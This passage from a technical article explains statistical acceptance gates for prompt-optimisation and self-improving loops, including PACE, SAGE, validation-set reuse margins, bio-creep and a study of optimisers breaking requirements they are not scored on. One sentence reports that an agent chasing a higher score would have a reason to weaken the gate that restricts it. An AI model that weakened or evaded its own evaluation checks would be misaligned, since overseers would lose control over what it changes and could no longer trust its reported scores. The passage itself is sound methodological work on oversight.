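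*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often this happens with small language models (Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion parameters). A second model proposed edits to the system prompt, and the loop scored each edit on the same 40 grade-school mathematics problems. The models' answers varied from run to run, and none of the edits was likely to help much. Another 120 problems, which the loop never used, showed whether each accepted edit had really improved accuracy.

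| Model size | Edits accepted per run | Share that did not improve accuracy | Change in accuracy by the end | Edits accepted per run with PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 points | 0.3 |
| 1.5 billion | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 points | 0.3 |
| 3 billion | 13.3 | 100% | 0.0 points | 0.0 |

*Results from ZayxShawn, averaged over three runs. The middle columns are for a gate that keeps any edit with a higher score.*

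An edit that changed nothing counts as a failure here, so the largest model could accept only useless edits and end up no worse. The middle model's loss is also uncertain, because it varied by 7 points between runs. The clearest result is the number of useless edits.

### A gate that bets on each result

PACE, the gate in the last column, runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same problems and ignores those where both succeed or both fail. It then treats the remaining problems as a series of bets:

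1. The candidate starts with a stake of 1.
2. Each problem that only the candidate solves multiplies the stake by 1.5.
3. Each problem that only the incumbent solves multiplies it by 0.5.
4. If the stake reaches 20, the gate accepts the candidate. If the problems run out first, the gate rejects it.

Eight wins in a row bring the stake to 25.6, above the required 20. With one loss the candidate needs ten wins, and with three losses it needs 13. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are at best fair, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. That limit holds even though the gate checks the stake after every problem and stops as soon as it reaches 20. An ordinary 5% test would raise false alarms more often than 1 time in 20 if a team checked it repeatedly and stopped at the first good result.

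In another experiment, ZayxShawn put a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it was a large, real improvement. The keep-if-higher gate accepted 3.0 to 3.4 edits per run, of which 30–42% did not help. PACE accepted only the real improvement in every run. When the harmful instruction was milder and removing it was worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 of them on average. The keep-if-higher gate gained all 18 but also accepted some bad edits.

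PACE will miss most small improvements. If it uses each of the 40 problems once, even a candidate that breaks nothing has to fix eight of them to be accepted, a gain of 20 percentage points. Its 5% limit on false acceptances also applies to each candidate separately, so in a run with 100 useless candidates, it could accept up to five on average.

### Reusing the validation set

Testing every candidate on new data would remove much of the problem, but labelled data is expensive, so loops reuse one validation set. Each result gives the optimiser some information about that set. An optimiser that can read the failed conversations could even write their answers into the prompt.

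*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) looks for ways to reuse a test set safely when developers update medical software. Developers learn only whether each candidate passed the gate, so the next candidate can depend on the test data only through the approvals and rejections so far.

This makes it possible to count every test the developer might run. There is one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates (one after an approval and one after a rejection), four possible third ones, and so on. Ten rounds give 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023, possible tests. To keep the chance of even one bad approval below 5%, a plain Bonferroni correction would divide 5% by 1,023. Each test would then use a threshold of about 0.005%, which few real improvements would pass.

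The researchers' methods waste less of that 5%. Developers can give a larger share to the tests they think most likely to happen, and when a candidate is approved, its share passes to later tests. A developer who expects every candidate to pass can even put the whole 5% on the first test. If the first candidate passes, the second test also gets 5%, but after one rejection nothing is left. The methods also account for the similarity between successive versions, which makes their test results less independent. In the researchers' experiments, the methods kept bad approvals under control and approved many more good updates than earlier corrections did.

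Such corrections work better for a few dozen updates than for a prompt optimiser that tries thousands. A simpler approach is to let the optimiser use its validation set freely and keep a second test set for the final candidate only. The team still has to count how often it uses the second set. If a candidate fails and the developers read the failures to fix them, the next candidate needs new test cases.

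### A margin that allows for reuse

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, derive a gate that remains valid however many times the loop uses the validation set. It accepts a candidate only if

$$\hat{R}_V(\text{new}) \le \hat{R}_V(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau)$$

Here R̂_V is the measured error rate on the validation set V, and τ is the smallest true improvement worth accepting. ε_V is an allowance for sampling error, large enough that, with high probability, every version the loop could produce has a measured error within ε_V of its true error. The measured error may then be up to ε_V too high for the old version and up to ε_V too low for the new one. Sampling error can therefore account for at most 2ε_V of the measured gain, and the true gain is at least τ.

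The size of the allowance depends on how many different versions the loop could produce:

$$\varepsilon_V \propto \sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta_V)}{n_V}}$$

n_V is the number of validation examples and δ_V is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. K limits the *capacity* of the whole family of possible versions, which is roughly how many arbitrary sets of answers they could fit. If an agent can keep adding features to itself without limit, it can eventually fit any validation set, and no margin is large enough. The gate therefore also rejects any candidate outside a family that the team has fixed in advance. The team must choose the family and the thresholds before it looks at the validation data.

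The margin, 2ε_V, can be very large. For a fixed list of 1,000 possible versions and 1,000 validation conversations, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) gives an ε_V of about 7.3 points at 95% confidence, so a candidate would need a measured gain of more than 14.6 points to be accepted. The support assistant fails only 14.1% of its conversations, so even a perfect candidate would be rejected. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 53,000 conversations. The margin is this large because the bound doesn't take into account how similar the versions are, whereas paired tests such as PACE benefit from that similarity.

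A positive τ also limits how many changes the loop can accept. If the current error rate is 14%, the best possible version in the family has an error rate of 6%, and τ is 1 percentage point, the loop can accept at most eight changes. The gate has to stay outside the agent's control, or none of this works. Wang, Dorchen and Jin point out that an agent seeking a higher score would have a reason to weaken the rule that restricts it.

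The guarantee covers only the average error rate. Candidate A's true average is 2.5 points lower than the incumbent's, so A would pass with a large enough validation set, and Spanish-speaking customers would be no better protected than before.

### Twenty losses of one point

If each release is allowed to score one point lower than the version before it, the Spanish score could fall from 84 to 64 over 20 releases, the same drop as under candidate A, without any release breaking the limit.

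An absolute floor stops this at the floor, but strong segments can still sink a long way. With a floor of 80 and a loss limit of 3 points, account questions could go from 88 to 85, then 82, then 80. The gate that rejected candidate C would have let the same loss through in three instalments. Comparing each candidate with a fixed reference version as well prevents this:

$$s_g(x_t) \ge \max\big(\tau_g,\ \ s_g(x_{t-1}) - \nu_g,\ \ s_g(x_{\text{ref}}) - \nu_g^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

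The last term limits the total loss since the reference version. If that limit is 4 points, the score on account questions cannot fall below 84, no matter how many releases there are.

Medical statisticians call this problem *bio-creep*. If each new drug may be slightly worse than the last approved one, a series of approvals can end with a drug that barely works. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem with diagnostic software. They judged each version on *sensitivity*, the share of ill patients it identifies as ill, and *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it identifies as healthy. An update was acceptable if it improved one and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points.

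In their first simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, with the two measures switching roles each time. Suppose both start at 90%, an invented figure. The first update gives 87.5% and 91.25%, and the second gives 88.75% on both. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, yet after two of them the software is worse on both measures. After 20, both would be at 77.5%. When the simulated regulator compared each update only with the latest approved version, this kind of decline happened consistently.

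Comparing each update only with the original version also did badly. In a second simulation, updates improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. Once the software was much better than the original, nearly any update could pass, including one that made it much worse. The policies that worked required each update to be acceptable against every version approved so far. They also limited the expected number of bad approvals over a period, instead of giving each test its own 5% error allowance.

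Few teams could rerun every old version of an AI product. A reasonable substitute is to keep the current version and one reference version, and to replace the reference only after a large, well-tested improvement. The team should rerun the reference on each new test set, because its recorded score may reflect luck or easier requests. If the vendor has retired the model behind the reference, the absolute floor is the only fixed limit left.

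Comparing with the reference also makes losses easier to detect. Detecting a 5-point loss spread over five releases takes about a twenty-fifth as much data as detecting the one-point loss in each. But results don't necessarily carry over when the underlying model changes. So, Liu and Long (2026) found in *Masked Erosion* that a harm check under one model may not show how much protection remains under another.

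### SAGE counts wins and losses

A gate can also check more closely what each change breaks. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) builds on SkillOpt, the optimiser that edits a page of advice for a model and keeps any edit that raises the selection score. It proposes edits the same way as SkillOpt and replaces only the gate.

It runs the current and the edited advice on the same validation items. A win is an item that only the edited version solves, and a loss is one that only the current version solves. Let w be the number of wins, ℓ the number of losses and n_S the number of items that the current version solves. SAGE accepts the edit only if it meets three conditions:

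1. The wins outweigh the losses, with each loss counting λ times as much as a win: w − λℓ > 0.
2. An exact test shows that this balance is unlikely to be luck: p < α.
3. The edit breaks no more than a fixed share c of the items already solved: ℓ / n_S ≤ c.

The test asks how often a candidate that only just breaks even would win at least w of the w + ℓ items on which the versions differ:

$$p = \Pr\big[\text{Bin}(w+\ell,\ q_\lambda) \ge w\big], \qquad q_\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

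Bin(w + ℓ, q_λ) is the number of wins in w + ℓ independent tries, each with probability q_λ. (The paper prints a strict inequality, but its statement that p equals 1 when the versions never differ is true only with ≥.)

If wins and losses count equally, λ is 1 and q is one half, so each item is a coin flip. Five wins and three losses then give

$$p = \frac{56 + 28 + 8 + 1}{2^8} = \frac{93}{256} \approx 0.36$$

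An edit that wins five items and loses three improves the score by two, so SkillOpt would keep it. But a break-even edit, which is equally likely to win or lose each changed item, would do at least as well more than a third of the time. That probability is (56 + 28 + 8 + 1)/256, or 0.36, where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get five, six, seven and eight wins in eight flips. Eight wins and no losses give a p of 1/256, or 0.004, which is convincing evidence that the edit helps. If a loss counts double, q, the chance that a break-even edit wins a changed item, rises to two thirds. Eight wins and no losses then give a p of 0.04, and adding one loss raises it to 0.14.

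Wang, Xia and colleagues tested both gates on five benchmarks with the models DeepSeek-V4-flash, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.6. Both gates had the same number of proposed edits and the same token budget.

| Benchmark | Solved items broken: SkillOpt | Solved items broken: SAGE | Final score: SkillOpt | Final score: SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath (research-level mathematics) | 34.8% | 0% | 36.9 | 52.3 |
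| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 17.4% | 0% | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| SearchQA (questions with search results) | 4.0% | 2.5% | 77.2 | 83.2 |
| OfficeQA Pro (questions about documents) | 41.5% | 0% | 39.4 | 52.2 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | 5.9% | 2.9% | 67.7 | 74.5 |

*Averages over four models, calculated from the results of Wang, Xia and colleagues.*

SAGE broke fewer solved items in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark and tied in the other. Its final score was higher in all 20, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing items in pairs accounted for 6.2 of those points, and the significance test added the other 2.5.

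A stricter gate can lead to a better final version because each accepted edit becomes the starting point for later ones. SAGE would reject some bad edits that SkillOpt accepts, which changes the rest of the run. The scores are for the two final versions and not the starting one, so they don't separate new improvements from avoided damage. The paper also gives only one score per combination, with no range, and doesn't report the values of λ, α and c, which the researchers tuned on separate data.

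Part of the difference in broken items may be noise, because some of those items would recover on a second try, as happened in the repeated runs of GPT-5.4 and its successors. SAGE also reuses its validation set at every step. Like PACE, it limits the error for a single comparison, not for the whole run.

### An edit that passes SAGE and ruins a segment

SAGE can count how many items an edit breaks, but it doesn't check whether those items belong to the same segment. Suppose a validation set has 400 items and the incumbent solves 300. A candidate solves 40 items the incumbent missed and breaks 16, so the score rises from 75% to 81%. All 16 broken items are in one 20-item segment, where the incumbent solves 17 items and the candidate solves one.

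| | Result | Limit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins minus losses (λ = 1) | 24 | above 0 | pass |
| Exact test | p ≈ 0.001 | below 0.05 | pass |
| Solved items broken | 5.3% | at most 10% | pass |
| Success rate in the segment | 5%, down from 85% | at least 80% | **fail** |

*Invented example.*

Counting each loss double would block this edit, since p rises to about 0.27. But the result depends on how well the candidate does elsewhere. With 60 wins instead of 40, p would be below 0.02 and the edit would pass, even though the segment would be in the same state. Tightening the cap to about 5% would also block this edit, but it would reject candidates whose 16 losses are scattered over the whole set and harm no group in particular.

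A segment floor can catch the collapse directly with only 20 items, but that is too few to show that a healthy segment meets its floor. A loop could therefore reject any candidate with an obvious collapse at each step, and the team could test every floor fully, with hundreds of cases per segment, only on the version it wants to release.

### Did prompt optimisers make citations worse?

A fall in a guardrail score can be misleading. Han and Kim (2026) *preregistered* their study, *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, by fixing their hypotheses, measures and tests before the main runs. They recorded these in a tagged version of their code, not in an external registry.

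The tests covered GEPA and two other prompt optimisers, MIPROv2 and TextGrad. MIPROv2 proposes instructions and learns to predict which will score well, and TextGrad revises a prompt using a model's written criticism. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed the new prompts. Each optimiser ran three times on each of three benchmarks, with at most 500 calls to the answering model per run.

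On HotpotQA, where an answer has to combine facts from several paragraphs, the initial prompt included four requirements:

- Reply with a single JSON object (a standard format for structured data) and nothing else.
- Cite the paragraphs that support the answer, using only titles in the text supplied.
- Answer "UNANSWERABLE" if the text doesn't contain the answer.
- Keep the answer to 20 words.

The optimisers' score covered only *exact match*, the share of answers identical to the reference answer. Simple programs checked the four requirements on 450 test questions. For each requirement, Han and Kim counted the questions where only the new prompt broke it, subtracted those where only the initial prompt did, and divided by the total. Running the initial prompt twice produced new violations on at most 0.7% of questions, so larger changes were unlikely to be noise.

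Exact match rose by 21 to 34 points, but citation violations also rose, by a net 22.3 points with GEPA, 41.6 with MIPROv2 and 10.7 with TextGrad. By the criterion fixed in advance, all three optimisers had damaged a requirement they were not scored on. This looked like a clear trade of citation compliance for accuracy.

But violations of the citation, length and "unanswerable" rules rose and fell together from run to run, which suggested a common cause. Han and Kim had limited each reply to 200 tokens. The optimised prompts led the model to write out its reasoning before the JSON object, and many replies hit the limit before the object appeared. The study counted a reply with no readable object as breaking every requirement about its content. Such replies accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations. All 1,629 unreadable replies in the study were exactly 200 tokens long.

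The researchers then ran the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

| HotpotQA | Initial prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Unreadable replies, 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Unreadable replies, 1,024 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net rise in citation violations, 200 tokens | – | 22.3 points | 41.6 points | 10.7 points |
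| Net rise in citation violations, 1,024 tokens | – | −3.6 points | −3.3 points | −2.2 points |

*Results from Han and Kim, averaged over three runs per optimiser.*

With more room, every reply was readable, citations improved slightly, and MIPROv2 went from the least to the most accurate optimiser. Violations of the length and "unanswerable" rules rose by at most half a point.

The damage under the 200-token limit was still real, because a customer would have received no answer. But a team that trusted the citation score would have added more instructions about citations, when it needed a higher token limit or a ban on reasoning before the answer. The share of unreadable replies would have been a better guardrail, and a team can check it before interpreting any other metric.

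One change remained at the higher limit, where between 26% and 62% of replies had reasoning before the JSON object, compared with 3% for the initial prompt. The scoring program searched each reply for an object, so this didn't affect exact match, but a product that expects pure JSON would fail on every such reply. Replies to the initial prompt usually had formatting marks around the object, but these are easier to strip out. Replies also became longer, with the 90th percentile rising from 85 tokens to between 235 and 355. The key phrase of the requirement was still in the optimised prompt in 61 of 63 cases, so the optimisers had not simply deleted the rules.

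The other benchmarks showed little harm. On SQuAD 2.0, which uses single passages, accuracy roughly doubled and the model broke the "unanswerable" rule less often. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the initial prompt already scored about 91% and the optimisers barely changed it. The strong result therefore comes from one benchmark and one answering model. Han and Kim also analysed the truncated replies only after seeing the data.

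### Two gates that blocked too much

Han and Kim also tried two gates, but neither met the criteria they had set beforehand. A gate had to at least halve the new violations and lower accuracy by no more than one point.

After optimisation, the *selection gate* retested the three best candidates from each run on 150 validation questions plus 50 unanswerable ones, and rejected any candidate with a net loss on any requirement. If none passed, it returned the initial prompt. On HotpotQA this happened in all nine runs, and exact match fell back to 18.7%. The candidates did break requirements under the 200-token limit, but rejecting them lost a gain of more than 20 points that changing one setting would have preserved. On SQuAD 2.0 the gate kept an optimised prompt in five of nine runs, and average accuracy was 50–61%, compared with 72–78% without the gate.

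During optimisation, the *in-loop gate* gave a score of zero to any reply that broke a requirement. The share of GEPA's replies in pure JSON rose from 19% to 74%, but its exact match was 6 points lower than without the gate. TextGrad's share rose from 64% to 78%, and its exact match was 14 points lower. MIPROv2 stalled and returned the initial prompt in all six of its runs on the two question-answering benchmarks. Replies to the initial prompt broke the format rule on more than 90% of questions, so nearly all of them scored zero. Han and Kim did not establish why this stopped MIPROv2 and not the others.

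### Why a rule of zero loss fails

The selection gate was so strict that it rejected the initial prompt when Han and Kim entered it as a candidate against itself in three HotpotQA runs. The prompt failed because one or two items had changed between runs.

Suppose a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent on four unrelated requirements, and the test has 200 items. For each requirement, two items on average change from pass to fail by chance, and two change from fail to pass. The candidate has about a 60% chance of avoiding a net loss on one requirement and a 0.60⁴, or 13%, chance of avoiding one on all four, so the gate would reject it 87% of the time.

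A larger test makes this worse because exact ties become rare. An equally good candidate's chance of avoiding a net loss on any one requirement falls towards one half, and its chance of passing all four falls towards 6%. If the gate instead tolerated a net loss of two items in 200, such a candidate would pass all four about 66% of the time.

That tolerance alone would also let some harmful candidates through, so a non-inferiority test is better where the team has enough data. If the versions disagree on 2% of items, showing that a loss is under 1 point takes about 1,200 items for a single requirement, six times as many as Han and Kim's gate had. A zero-loss rule makes sense only for failures so serious that a team would rather reject a good candidate than risk one more failure. Even then, the team should rerun the failed item before rejecting the candidate.
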